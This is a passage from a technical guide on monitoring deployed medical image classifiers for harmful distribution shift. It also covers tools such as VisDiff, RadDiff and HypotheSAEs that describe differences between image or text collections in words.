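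The Mayo Clinic mostly relies on simpler measures. Its staff track scanner settings, patient demographics, failures and the number of times each algorithm runs, and they review each algorithm once a year. One week, the number of runs dropped to zero for an algorithm that maps nerve fibres on MRI scans. Cook and colleagues traced this to a change in the scans' text descriptions, which the clinic's software used to decide where to send them. The scans could have looked exactly as before, in which case a test on their embeddings would have detected nothing.

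## Connecting an alarm to the monitored model's errors

After an alarm, the hospital can label some of the new images to check whether its tumour classifier has become less accurate. When labels are scarce, it can also use a test that depends more on the classifier.

### Testing the classifier's own features

If the vendor gives the hospital access to the output of one of the classifier's inner layers, the hospital can apply the usual MMD permutation test to that output. This avoids differences in preprocessing and prevents alarms about changes that the classifier has discarded by that layer. A later layer is closer to the predictions but discards more information about the input.

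However, the classifier's features can leave out information that matters. Suppose a new kind of tumour appears as a faint haze that the classifier never learned to recognise, so patients with it get the same features as healthy ones. If they replace healthy patients in the window, the distribution of features doesn't change, although the classifier misses all the new tumours. The images have changed, but for the classifier's features this is a concept shift, because patients with the same features are now more likely to have a tumour. No test on these features or on the classifier's outputs can detect the shift, but a test on a separate encoder's embeddings might.

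These tests can also lack power in small windows. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) tried a test based on the Mahalanobis distance in the monitored model's features. On lymph-node slides from new hospitals, it detected the shift in 16% of windows of 10 images and 89% of windows of 50. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of a standard set of small everyday pictures, it detected the shift in only 4% of windows of 50, roughly its false alarm rate. Classifiers do worse on both new sets of images, so both shifts are harmful.

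### Labelling the images that differ most

A separate encoder can help the hospital choose which images to label. If $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are the reference embeddings and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ those of the window, each window image gets the score

$$s(y_j)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_j,y_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}k(y_j,x_i)$$

The score is high for a type of image that has become more common. Radiologists then label a sample of the high-scoring images, one per patient, without seeing the classifier's output. A single strange image resembles nothing in either set and scores near zero, so finding such images requires measuring their distance to the nearest reference image instead.

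Suppose the classifier's known accuracy is 90%, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%, with a 5% false alarm rate. Only a fall matters, so the test is one-sided and 1.645 replaces the earlier 1.96. The number of labels is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}+0.84\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}}{0.9-0.8}\right)^2\approx69$$

Errors come in whole numbers, so the exact number of labels needed is slightly higher. With 78 labels and an alarm at 13 or more errors, the false alarm rate is 4.5% and the detection rate is 81%. Detecting a fall in accuracy to 85% takes about 250 labels.

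Choosing which images to label helps when a shift affects only part of the window. Suppose a new portable machine took a fifth of the X-rays, and the model's accuracy fell to 80% on those but stayed at 90% on the rest. Overall accuracy is then 88%, and detecting this fall from a random sample takes about 1,470 labels. If the encoder identifies the new machine's images perfectly, 78 labels from those images are enough. If only half of the selected images come from that machine, accuracy on the selection is 85% and the hospital needs about 250 labels.

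The selected images don't represent the whole window. Unusual images may also be harder to classify even without a shift, so the hospital should compare them with equally unusual reference images. To estimate overall accuracy, it can label random samples from both the high-scoring fifth and the rest, then weight each group's accuracy by its share of the images: $0.2\times80\%+0.8\times90\%=88\%$.

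Overall accuracy can also stay high when the model misses tumours. Checking whether the share of tumours caught has fallen from 90% to 80% takes 78 patients with tumours. If 1% of patients have a tumour, a random sample would need about 7,800 X-rays to include that many.

Dolin and colleagues recommend testing separately for a change in the data and a fall in performance, with a tolerance for the fall. Allowing this tolerance increases the number of labels needed. If the hospital accepts a fall of up to five points, it needs about 340 labels, because it has to distinguish 80% from 85% instead of from 90%.

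### Detectron

Ginsberg and colleagues' method, Detectron, needs no labels from the window. It trains new models that fit the reference data as well as the monitored model does but predict differently from it on the window. If such models are easy to find, the reference data don't determine the right predictions for the new images, so the monitored model's predictions there are doubtful.

1. The program starts with the monitored model $f$, its labelled training data $P$ and the unlabelled window $Q$.
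2. It trains a model $g$ of the same type to minimise
$$\sum_{(x,y)\in P}\ell(g(x),y)+\frac{1}{|Q|+1}\sum_{x\in Q}\tilde\ell(g(x),f(x))$$
Here $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $\tilde\ell$ is small when $g$ gives its probability to classes other than the one $f$ predicts. (The formula leaves out a constant factor.)
3. It removes the images on which $g$ disagrees with $f$ and trains another model on the rest, up to five in all. The statistic is the share of the window on which at least one model disagreed.
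4. It repeats the procedure 100 times on unseen reference images, using sets of the same size as the window. An alarm follows if the window's disagreement exceeds 95% of these results.

The weight in step 2 gives priority to the reference data. For a window of 10 images, the weight is 1/11, so disagreeing on all ten counts for less than classifying one more reference image correctly. A second version of Detectron compares the entropy of the models' combined predictions, which measures how uncertain those predictions are.

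The method can fail if training runs too long, because the new models then learn to disagree on everything, including the unshifted images. It also requires the original training data, which a hospital that bought its classifier may not have. The method is meant to detect harmful shifts, but the theorem behind it proves only that excess disagreement implies a change in the inputs. All three shifts in the main experiments were harmful, so those results don't show how often Detectron ignores harmless ones.

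### D3M

In 2025, another Toronto group that included Krishnan published a cheaper method, D3M. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, replace the classifier's last layer with one that produces a distribution of possible scores for each class. D3M works in three stages:

1. **Train.** The developer trains the classifier with this layer. Its average prediction is the one that users see.
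2. **Calibrate.** The program draws many batches of held-out reference inputs. For each batch it samples many alternative sets of predictions and records the highest rate of disagreement with the average prediction.
3. **Deploy.** It computes the same maximum for the window and raises an alarm if this exceeds a chosen percentile of the calibration results.

Monitoring then requires neither the training data nor any retraining. The table shows how often each method detected the two image shifts described above.

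| Method | Slides, 10 images | Slides, 50 images | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output test | 16% | 87% | 7% | 12% |
| MMD with a trained kernel | 42% | 69% | 24% | 5% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 97% | 96% | 37% | 83% |
| Detectron, entropy | 97% | 100% | 35% | 92% |
| D3M | 89% | 99% | 40% | 74% |

The comparison gives D3M an advantage, because Nguyen and colleagues allowed it a false alarm rate of up to 10%, while the figures they print for the other methods match those that Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also leave out the entropy version of Detectron. Neither study tested MMD on a frozen monitoring encoder, and researchers had previously validated MMD with a trained kernel only on samples of 200 or more.

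D3M stood out more when the shift was harmless. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within 14 days, using hospital records from before 2018. The model's performance hardly fell in later half-year periods, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When they instead trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients of other ages to the window, performance fell clearly and every method detected the shift.

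The theory gives less support than the paper suggests. Assuming that the correct label for each input stays the same, the paper proves that a shift is harmful if it raises the disagreement rate between two models by at least $2(\kappa+\epsilon)$, where $\kappa$ is the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs and $\epsilon$ is a limit on the models' error on reference data. No real shift can meet this condition, because the inputs on which two fixed models disagree are themselves a set of inputs, so the disagreement rate can rise by at most $\kappa$. Extra disagreement is therefore only a reason to suspect harm.

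Nguyen and colleagues also identify a case in which D3M fails at any window size. If the monitored model is poor, alternative models that fit the reference data may disagree with it more on the reference data than on the window. The detection rate then stays close to the false alarm rate.

Overconfidence is probably a more common problem. D3M draws its alternative predictions at random from the model's own probabilities, so the disagreement rate mostly reflects average confidence. A new scanner that makes the classifier wrong and more confident could go undetected, as it could with the confidence index described earlier.

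### Tracking error over time

Detectron and D3M test one window at a time, whereas *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) updates its evidence as labelled cases arrive. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error since monitoring began exceeds an upper bound on the reference error plus a tolerance. The bounds hold simultaneously at all times, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit.

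*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for new labels by training a second model on labelled reference data to predict the monitored model's error on each input. These predictions are usually inaccurate, so the method uses them only to mark inputs that are likely to have a high error. It chooses the cut-off on other labelled data so that less than a fifth of the marks are wrong. During monitoring, it tracks the share of inputs that are marked and subtracts the share that were wrongly marked in the reference data.

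This method assumes that wrong marks don't become more common after the shift. A new scanner can cause a false alarm by making easy images look difficult, or cause the program to miss the harm by making difficult images look easy.

Across more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones on average, and 11% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average predicted error instead detected 67% of harmful shifts, and 41% of the alarms were false. In US census data, where models trained in one state were used in other states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false.

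A few new labels can replace the assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use another model to guess the missing labels, then correct the error estimate with real ones. Suppose the guessed labels give an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled images. On a labelled sample, the guessed labels give 10% and the real labels give 16%. The corrected estimate is $12\%+(16\%-10\%)=18\%$.

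Because the estimate uses real labels, this method can detect concept shift even when the inputs stay the same, which no method without labels can do. The labelled images must be a random sample of the current ones, so the hospital can't simply reuse the images it chose for being unusual.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to everyday pictures. Each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled pictures. The model's error passed the permitted level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 using the labelled pictures alone, so it needed about 40 fewer labels. A method that used no labels did not raise an alarm during the experiment. The permitted false alarm probability was a generous 25%.

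All these trackers average over the whole period since monitoring began, which delays the alarm after a long stretch of good performance. If the error rate is 10% for 1,000 images and then jumps to 20%, the average passes 15% only after another 1,000 images. The hospital could restart the average every few months, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Deciding when to act

The hospital has to write its own plan for responding to alarms. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* points out that recent harmful-shift tests, including those of Amoukou and Nguyen, don't provide one.

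The hospital can base the alarm threshold on past changes that proved harmless. Suppose labelled checks found that the classifier worked normally in 24 past months. If the hospital acts only when a new month's distance exceeds the distances for all 24, a comparable month has a 1 in 25 chance of setting off an alarm. This reduces alarms about holidays and flu seasons, but the classifier can still get worse while the distance stays below the threshold. PathGen-CLIP's embeddings moved equally far at the hospital where it got worse and the one where it slightly improved.

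False alarms add up quickly when a test is repeated. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Twenty independent monitors with that rate would raise at least one in 64% of weeks, so Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that control false alarms across all monitors together. If staff label 78 images after each alarm, they will label about 200 images a year because of false alarms from a single weekly test. The larger danger is that they stop taking alarms seriously. Ginsberg and colleagues also warn that a hospital may be denied a model that would have helped its patients because its data triggered the test.

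A sensible policy is to log small shifts for periodic review, label images after larger ones, and suspend the classifier only when labels show harm or a failure is obvious. The hospital should also label a small random sample every month regardless of alarms, since a new diagnostic guideline may change the correct labels without changing the images.

A shift with no measured harm still deserves review, partly because the measurement is imprecise. If 8 of 78 labelled predictions are wrong, the measured accuracy is 90%, but the true accuracy could plausibly be from 81% to 95%. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, calls a shift benign if accuracy falls by less than about 4.8 points on 1,280 cases. This limit is deliberately set to avoid declaring harm too readily, so a real fall of four points would count as benign.

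The old validation results also no longer describe the images the classifier receives. The classifier may work well on the new scanner's images overall and still fail on a group too small to appear in the labelled sample. The hospital shouldn't add the new images to the reference set until it has labelled enough of them to measure the classifier's performance, because later tests will treat everything in that set as data on which the classifier is known to work.

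## Describing a shift between image sets in words

After an alarm, the hospital needs to know how the X-rays have changed to decide what to do next, and the p-value doesn't show this. If the new X-rays are grainier, someone should call the scanner's vendor. If many more patients have chest tubes, the hospital may need to re-test the tumour classifier on such patients and perhaps retrain it. Staff can look through the images, but comparing 500 new X-rays with 2,000 old ones is slow, and they may overlook a difference that affects one image in five. Several research groups have therefore written programs that compare two sets of images and describe the difference in words.

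### How VisDiff works

The best known of these programs is VisDiff, which Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*. It adapts an earlier method for comparing collections of text. To find out what has become more common in the window, VisDiff works as follows:

1. The program draws 20 random images from the window and 20 from the reference set.
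2. BLIP-2, a vision-language model, writes a caption for each image. The captions average only 41 characters.
3. The language model GPT-4 reads both lists of captions and proposes ten descriptions that should fit the window better than the reference set. The program goes through steps 1 to 3 three times, which gives 30 candidates.
4. CLIP embeds every candidate and every image in both sets. An image's score for a candidate is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.
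5. For each candidate, the program computes the AUROC, here the probability that a random window image scores higher than a random reference image. It drops candidates whose scores don't differ significantly between the sets and ranks the rest by AUROC.

To find out what has become rarer, the hospital swaps the two sets and runs the program again.

### What the score means

Suppose one candidate is "chest tube", and 60% of the X-rays in the window show one, compared with 20% in the reference set. Suppose also that the scoring model outputs only yes or no and is always correct. If we draw one X-ray from each set, the chance that only the window's shows a tube is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. The two outputs are the same 44% of the time, and a tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70, a modest score even though the share of X-rays showing a tube has tripled.

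Errors lower it further. Let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of window and reference images that fit the description, and let $A$ be the AUROC with which the scoring model separates images that fit from images that don't. If the model is equally reliable on both sets, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=0.5+(p-q)(A-0.5)$$

With a perfect model, $A$ is 1 and the score is again 0.70. It falls to 0.62 if $A$ is 0.8 and to 0.54 if $A$ is 0.6. If the model can't recognise chest tubes at all, the score is 0.5 however many tubes there are. The ranking therefore favours features that are easy to recognise. For example, a feature with an $A$ of 0.95 that appears in 15% of the window and none of the reference set scores 0.57, and would outrank the tubes if they scored 0.54.

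The formula no longer holds if the new scanner changes the error rate. Suppose 20% of patients in both sets have hazy lungs, and the scoring model correctly answers yes for 90% of them. It also wrongly answers yes for 5% of clear lungs on the old images, but for 25% on the new ones because they are blurrier. The share of yes answers rises from 22% to 38%, and "hazy lungs" gets a score of 0.58. The hospital would then look for a change in its patients even though only the sharpness of the images had changed.

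### Results on VisDiffBench

Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on their benchmark VisDiffBench, which contains 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. For each of 150 pairs, GPT-4 wrote two search phrases, and the researchers downloaded the top 100 Bing results for each phrase. These pairs are classed as easy (such as dogs versus cats playing in a park), medium (SUVs versus sedans) or hard (sushi with salmon versus sushi with tuna). The other 37 pairs compare ordinary ImageNet photographs with versions in another style or setting, such as sketches or night scenes. GPT-4 graded VisDiff's answers, giving half credit for a partial match.

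| Pairs | Top answer | Best of top five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88% | 99% |
| Medium | 75% | 86% |
| Hard | 61% | 80% |
| Altered ImageNet photographs | 78% | 96% |

When people described the same pairs of image sets, their answers matched the official one 76% of the time, so some VisDiff answers counted as errors may correctly describe another difference between the sets.

In further tests on the hard pairs, removing the scoring stage lowered accuracy for the top answer from 61% to 54%. Replacing CLIP with a model that answers yes or no about each image lowered it to 38%, probably because CLIP's graded scores contain more information. GPT-3.5 did almost as well as GPT-4, at 60%. Using captions nearly ten times as long lowered accuracy to 51%.

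VisDiff's models are now several generations old, and its test sets were much cleaner than a hospital's data. When Dunlap and colleagues mixed the hard pairs so that each kind of image made up 70% of one set and 30% of the other, accuracy fell from 63% to 49%. The chest tube example has the same gap of 40 percentage points.

### Newer methods and rare differences

Later work has changed what the language model receives. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) replaces the captions of single images with a graph summarising each whole set, which gave better descriptions in five of six comparisons. In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) rebuilt VisDiff with current open models and gave the images directly to a vision-language model. This worked about as well as using captions, so captions are no longer necessary.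 With images, the top answer was right for 73% of pairs of image sets from the web, but for only 56% and 64% in two collections taken from real vehicle recordings.

They also diluted 39 of the pairs from vehicle recordings by adding images of similar objects to both sets. Accuracy stayed about the same until the added images made up about half of each set and then dropped quickly, and no version was reliable for very rare differences. Random sampling explains part of this. If 5% of the window's images show something new, a sample of 20 contains one on average, but 36% of samples contain none. If 1% do, there is a 55% chance that none of the three samples contains one.

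*LatentDiff*, by Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), uses CLIP embeddings to find the relevant images before any captioning. One part trains a small classifier to separate the two sets' embeddings, then captions only the ten most typical images from each set. The other part uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large stock, each ideally standing for one concept. It finds the features whose activity differs most between the sets and labels them with the closest words from a list of 20,000.

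To test this, Flora and colleagues built pairs of photograph sets with a common subject, such as dogs. In one set of each pair, 5% to 50% of the images also showed something absent from the other, such as surfboards. They used a sentence encoder to score each description's similarity to the correct word. The combined method averaged 0.68, compared with 0.30 for VisDiff. The sparse autoencoder alone reached 0.55 and took about one hour, while VisDiff took more than five. A description can score well without containing the correct word, though, and LatentDiff's top five answers included the exact word only 24% of the time. On VisDiff's own medium and hard pairs, where the differences aren't rare, the autoencoder was only 0.01 to 0.03 ahead.

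A related method in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) averages how strongly each attribute applies to the images in each of two sets, then subtracts one set's averages from the other's. For a collection of sketches, "colorless" and "gray" were among the attributes that rose most. These words describe the change in appearance well, but a new scanner would cause a much smaller change.

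### Chest X-rays

*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested VisDiff on 57 pairs of chest X-ray sets, with about 600 images per pair and differences that radiologists had approved. VisDiff got the equivalent of only one pair right. *RadDiff* then improved it step by step. The last column shows how often the correct description appeared anywhere in the list.

| Version | Top answer correct | Correct answer in the list |
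|---|---|---|
| VisDiff | 2% | 29% |
| Captions from a medical model | 10% | 78% |
| Scores from a medical model too | 29% | 78% |
| Prompts written for radiology | 30% | 84% |
| Images shown alongside the captions | 33% | 87% |
| Best candidates fed back for further rounds | 44–46% | 86–89% |
| Zooming in on relevant regions (full RadDiff) | 47% | 90% |

The second and third rows show that finding the correct description and ranking it first are separate problems. With medical captions, the list included the correct description for most pairs, but general-purpose CLIP rarely ranked it first. Replacing CLIP with CheXzero, a similar model trained on chest X-rays, tripled the accuracy of the top answer but did not put the correct description in the list more often. In the full version, the correct description is nearly always in the list but still comes first less than half the time, so a radiologist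 should read more than the first line. The benefit of the final step is less certain, because its gain over the best earlier version was one pair. On the 13 hard pairs, RadDiff's accuracy was 23%.

Nearly all 57 pairs differ in disease, anatomy, or tubes and lines. One compares examinations with a single view to examinations with two, but none involves a change of scanner, exposure or processing. RadDiff's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether it would recognise such a change. One of its prompts also instructs the model to eliminate artefacts and prioritise diagnostically relevant features. That is reasonable for studying a disease, but a hospital monitoring its images may need to know about artefacts.

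### How a description can mislead

A caption usually names the subject of a picture and omits its noise, contrast and compression. BLIP-2's captions were too general even to distinguish cupcakes with buttercream from cupcakes with fondant. A medical captioning model writes something like a radiology report, which covers the lungs and heart but seldom the grain of the image. If no caption mentions the grain, the language model has no basis for proposing it as the shift.

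The hospital can add its own candidates, such as "grainy X-ray", but CLIP still has to score them. Because CLIP learned from captions, its embeddings may barely change with grain, and a correct description would then score close to 0.5. An encoder such as DINOv2 could raise an alarm about a change for which CLIP gives every candidate a low score, so a short or empty list is no reason to dismiss the alarm.

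Benchmarks have done little to expose this problem. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that VisDiffBench has no differences in image quality, or in the size and position of objects. *VDiff-Bench* (2026) does include low-level changes, but it compares single images rather than sets. It tests whether a model can tell the real change from plausible alternatives that the images don't support.

A true description may also be unrelated to what set off the alarm. For example, the new scanner might be in the emergency department, where more patients have chest tubes, and its detector might add a faint grid pattern to every image. The grid could set off the alarm and cause classification errors, even though "chest tube" ranks first in the list of descriptions. Retraining on more patients with tubes would not fix those errors.

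Descriptions can also be too narrow. When Dunlap and colleagues compared birds in flight with aeroplanes, "Images of seagulls in flight" ranked above "birds in flight". They attribute this to outlying similarity scores, but AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a few extreme values can't change it much. A likelier reason is that CLIP scores images of any bird as more similar to "seagulls" than it does images of aeroplanes.

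Language models can also produce details that sound expert but have little support. Shen and colleagues used RadDiff to study how a classifier could distinguish the X-rays of White and Asian patients. According to the resulting list, White patients more often had a breathing tube about 3.5 cm above the point where the windpipe divides. This sounds like a radiology report, but a CLIP-type model is unlikely to be able to measure such a distance. For Asian patients, the list included both more normal findings and more mentions of a large mass in the right upper lung. Shen and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on differences in how hospitals acquired the images. They may be right, but their conclusion rests largely on earlier research, because the list contains devices and diseases rather than scanner settings.

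### Checking a description

VisDiff scores its candidate descriptions on all the images, including the ones that suggested them. In sets of 100, three samples of 20 cover about 49 different images on average, so a chance difference between the samples can both suggest a description and raise its score. It is safer to propose candidates from one half of each set and score them on the other, keeping each patient's images in the same half.

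Dunlap and colleagues did something similar when they compared two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They proposed differences using pictures generated from one collection of prompts, then scored those differences on pictures from another. "Vibrant colors" scored 0.72 on the first collection and 0.70 on the second, and direct measurement confirmed that the newer version's colours were more saturated. Another description, "artworks placed on stands or in frames", scored 0.66 on the second collection. An edge detector found white borders in 13.6% of the newer version's pictures and 5.4% of the older version's. By the formula above, a perfect detector of such borders would score only 0.54, so CLIP was probably responding to something else too.

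The hospital should also run the whole program on two random samples of the reference set, with the same sizes as in the real comparison. Any difference it describes there is a false alarm. VisDiff's significance filter doesn't prevent false alarms, because one or two of every 30 false candidates will pass a cut-off of 0.05 by chance. If the hospital does 19 such runs and accepts the top description from the real comparison only when it scores higher than the top descriptions from all 19, the chance of accepting a false one is about 5%.

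This check is especially important for methods that skip the scoring stage. Truetsch and colleagues tried a version in which a vision-language model is given 100 images from each set and ranks the differences itself. They then shuffled the two sets together until both contained equal amounts of each kind of image, and the model still gave the original difference in 35% of cases. They suggest that it recognised the two kinds of image in the mixture and described the contrast between them.

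Records kept with the images can provide independent evidence for a description. When VisDiff compared ImageNet with ImageNetV2, a later collection on which classifiers do worse, its top description was "photos taken from Instagram". According to the records, the ImageNetV2 photographs were uploaded between 2012 and 2014, whereas the ImageNet ones date from 2010 or earlier. The dates support a difference in period, but not Instagram in particular, and they don't establish why the classifiers do worse. A hospital has more detailed records, such as the machine, exposure and software version. If portable machines have become more common, the hospital can repeat the comparison using only portable X-rays. If "chest tube" no longer appears among the descriptions, the change in machines probably explains why it appeared before.

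General facts about the world are weaker evidence. Truetsch and colleagues compared images of pedestrians in Singapore and Boston, and supported the description "people wearing t-shirts" by citing the cities' average temperatures, 27.8 °C and 11.0 °C. The temperatures make the description plausible, but counting T-shirts in a few hundred of the images would have tested it.

To find out whether a described difference explains the alarm, the hospital can remove that difference and test again. In the chest tube example, a window of 500 has 300 X-rays with a tube and 200 without. Keeping all 200 without a tube and a random 50 with one lowers the share of tubes to 20%, as in the reference set. The hospital then repeats the embedding test on these 250 images. Because a smaller window has less power, the hospital should also test several random sets of 250 that still have 60% tubes. If those sets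 raise alarms and the matched set doesn't, most of the shift comes from the tubes or something that goes with them, such as the portable machine. If the matched set still raises an alarm, something else has changed.

People should label the images for this step. If the hospital uses a model that correctly labels 80% of X-rays with a tube and 80% of those without, matching on its labels lowers the true share of tubes only from 60% to 46%. The alarm would probably continue even though the description was correct.

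None of these checks shows whether the difference harms the classifier. To find out, the hospital can compare the classifier's accuracy on labelled images with and without the described feature. Dunlap and colleagues did this after VisDiff suggested that two ImageNet classifiers made more mistakes on pictures of people interacting with objects. They used an object detector to find pictures containing people, and both classifiers were about three percentage points less accurate on these. If the tumour classifier is equally accurate on old X-rays with and without chest tubes, more tubes alone are unlikely to harm it, and the hospital should look for another cause before retraining.

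## Describing a shift between text collections in words

When a test flags a shift in clinical notes, the hospital has to find out what changed, just as it does with X-rays. Programs could already describe such changes in words for text collections before VisDiff adapted the method to images.

### Proposing and verifying statements

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) set out the task in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. Given two collections of texts, the program has to find a statement that is true more often of texts from one collection than of texts from the other. For clinical notes, the statement might be "mentions a fall at home". Their program works as follows:

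1. A small classifier learns to tell the two collections apart. The program uses it to pick out texts that show the difference clearly.
2. GPT-3 reads five texts from each collection and proposes a statement. The program repeats this with other texts, some of them chosen at random, until it has 60 candidates.
3. A second language model, the verifier, reads one text from each collection and answers whether the statement fits the new text better than the old one. It then answers again with the texts swapped. The pair scores 1 if both answers favour the new text, 0 if both favour the old one, and 0.5 otherwise.
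4. The program averages each candidate's score over 400 random pairs and outputs the five best candidates.

GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, so Zhong and colleagues gave it only a few texts. They also fine-tuned both models on 302 statements with matching example texts.

The program was tested on 54 pairs of collections that people had already described, such as texts about sport and texts about other subjects. The table shows how often at least one of the five statements had the same or nearly the same meaning as a human description.

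| Version | Tasks with a close match |
|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3, no verifier | 7% |
| With the verifier | 31% |
| With a fine-tuned proposer too | 61% |
| Larger GPT-3, fine-tuned, with the verifier | 76% |

The program also correctly described the shifts within several pairs of public datasets. It described a dataset built from image captions with "describes a picture", and one built from questions with "contains a question". These shifts are large and the datasets come from different sources, so they are much easier to describe than a gradual change in one hospital's notes.

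### The user's goal and the validity score

Two collections usually differ in many ways, most of which don't interest the user. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore added the user's goal to the proposer's instructions in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*. For example, a hospital could write that it wants to know how its patients' conditions have changed, which should discourage the proposer from describing a new document header.

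They also replaced the pairwise score with a simpler one, *validity*. If $T(h,x)$ is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that statement $h$ is true of text $x$, the validity of $h$ for collections $A$ and $B$ is

$$V(h)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}[T(h,x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}[T(h,x)]$$

When every judgement is yes or no, validity is the share of texts in one collection for which the statement holds, minus the share in the other. If 20% of new notes and 10% of old ones mention a fall at home, the validity is 0.10. If the verifier makes no mistakes, the pairwise score is 0.55, the same as VisDiff's score with a perfect scoring model.

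A language model wrote 300 pairs of text collections to test the program. The collections in each pair differed in two ways. For example, one might be in English and mostly about sport, and the other in French and mostly about art. If the stated goal was to compare topics, an answer about the language counted as wrong. Another model judged whether the program's top statement matched the correct one.

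| Version | GPT-3 as proposer | GPT-4 as proposer |
|---|---|---|
| No goal, no verifier | 1% | 5% |
| Goal only | 4% | 8% |
| Verifier only | 2% | 15% |
| Goal and verifier | 12% | 27% |

The goal and the verifier both help, but even the best version was wrong nearly three times in four. This may be partly because the verifier ranks candidates by validity alone. A single irrelevant candidate about the language has a validity of 1 and can outrank a correct statement about the topic. On real collections, the three raters judged 79% of GPT-3's candidates fully relevant when it was given the goal, compared with 52% when it wasn't.

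The program also produced 3,296 statements about 675 real pairs of collections, and Zhong and colleagues paid people to check 21 of the statements on new texts. Thirteen passed, including the statement that reviews of Air Canada's low-cost airline mention a lack of legroom more often than reviews of Air Canada itself. The researchers had chosen statements that seemed likely to pass, so this pass rate doesn't apply to the rest.

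### Correcting for sixty candidates

If 60 candidate statements are all equally common in both collections, about three will pass a p-value cut-off of 0.05 by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 95%. With the Bonferroni correction, each p-value has to be below $0.05/60$, or about 0.0008, which keeps the chance of accepting any false statement at or below 5%.

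This calculation is valid only on texts that the proposer has not read. On texts it has read, the relevant number is how many statements it could have made, rather than 60, and nobody knows that number. If it in effect picked the most striking of 10,000 statements that are equally common in both populations, about eight of the 10,000 would have p-values below 0.0008 by chance. The 2023 program screened its candidates on the same half of the texts it drew its examples from, although the 21 human checks used the other half. As with X-rays, the hospital should propose statements from one half of its notes and test them on the other.

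The stricter cut-off requires more notes. For the statement whose share rises from 10% to 20%, a one-sided test with 80% power needs about 155 notes from each period if only that statement is tested, but about 400 if it is one of 60 candidates. If the hospital has 500 notes from each period and sets aside half for testing, it will confirm the statement as one of the 60 only about half the time.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which Zhong and colleagues used for their 21 statements, is less strict. It limits the average share of false statements among those that pass (to 10% in their case), rather than the chance that any false statement passes. This is reasonable if staff will investigate each statement before acting on it.

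### Starting from a sparse autoencoder

Another approach looks for the difference in the embeddings and uses a language model only to name it. The best-known example is HypotheSAEs, from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. Like LatentDiff, it uses a sparse autoencoder, which computes the features $z$ of an embedding $e$ and a reconstruction $\hat e$ as follows:

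$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(e-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\right)\right),\qquad \hat e=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $z$ lists how active each feature is. TopK sets all but the $k$ largest values to zero, and ReLU replaces any negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$ so that the reconstruction $\hat e$ is close to $e$. Since the network can use only a few features per text, each feature tends to stand for one recognisable concept.

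HypotheSAEs then fits a regression that predicts a chosen property of each text. When the goal is to describe a shift, the property is which collection the text came from. The regression includes a penalty that sets most features' weights to zero. For each feature with a nonzero weight, GPT-4o compares ten texts in which the feature is strongly active with ten in which it is weakly active and proposes several labels. The program keeps the label that best predicts which of 200 other texts activate the feature strongly.

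The label matters because the hospital will act on it rather than on the feature. Movva and colleagues prove a bound on how much can be lost in labelling. The *separation* of a feature or label is the share of new notes among notes that have it, minus the share among notes that don't. If the feature and its label are each present in 10% of notes, and 85% of the notes with each one also have the other, their separations can differ by at most $0.15/0.9$, or about 0.17. Suppose half of all notes are new, but 80% of the notes with the feature are. The feature's separation is then about 0.33, so the label's must be at least about 0.17.

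A rare feature can have a high separation and a low validity. For example, a feature that appears in 16% of new notes and 4% of old ones has a validity of only 0.12. A hospital will therefore find more of the rare changes if it ranks features by separation than if it ranks them by validity, which favours common changes.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compare feature frequencies instead of fitting a regression. They pass each text through Llama 3.3 70B, a large open language model, and use a ready-made autoencoder with 65,536 features. They count a feature as present if it is active anywhere in the text. They then subtract each feature's frequency in one collection from its frequency in the other, relabel the 200 features with the largest differences, and have a language model summarise them in at most ten statements. On collections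 with known differences in film genre or tone, the top five features scored 0.75 and 0.80 for similarity to the correct answer, where 1 means the same and 0.5 means related.

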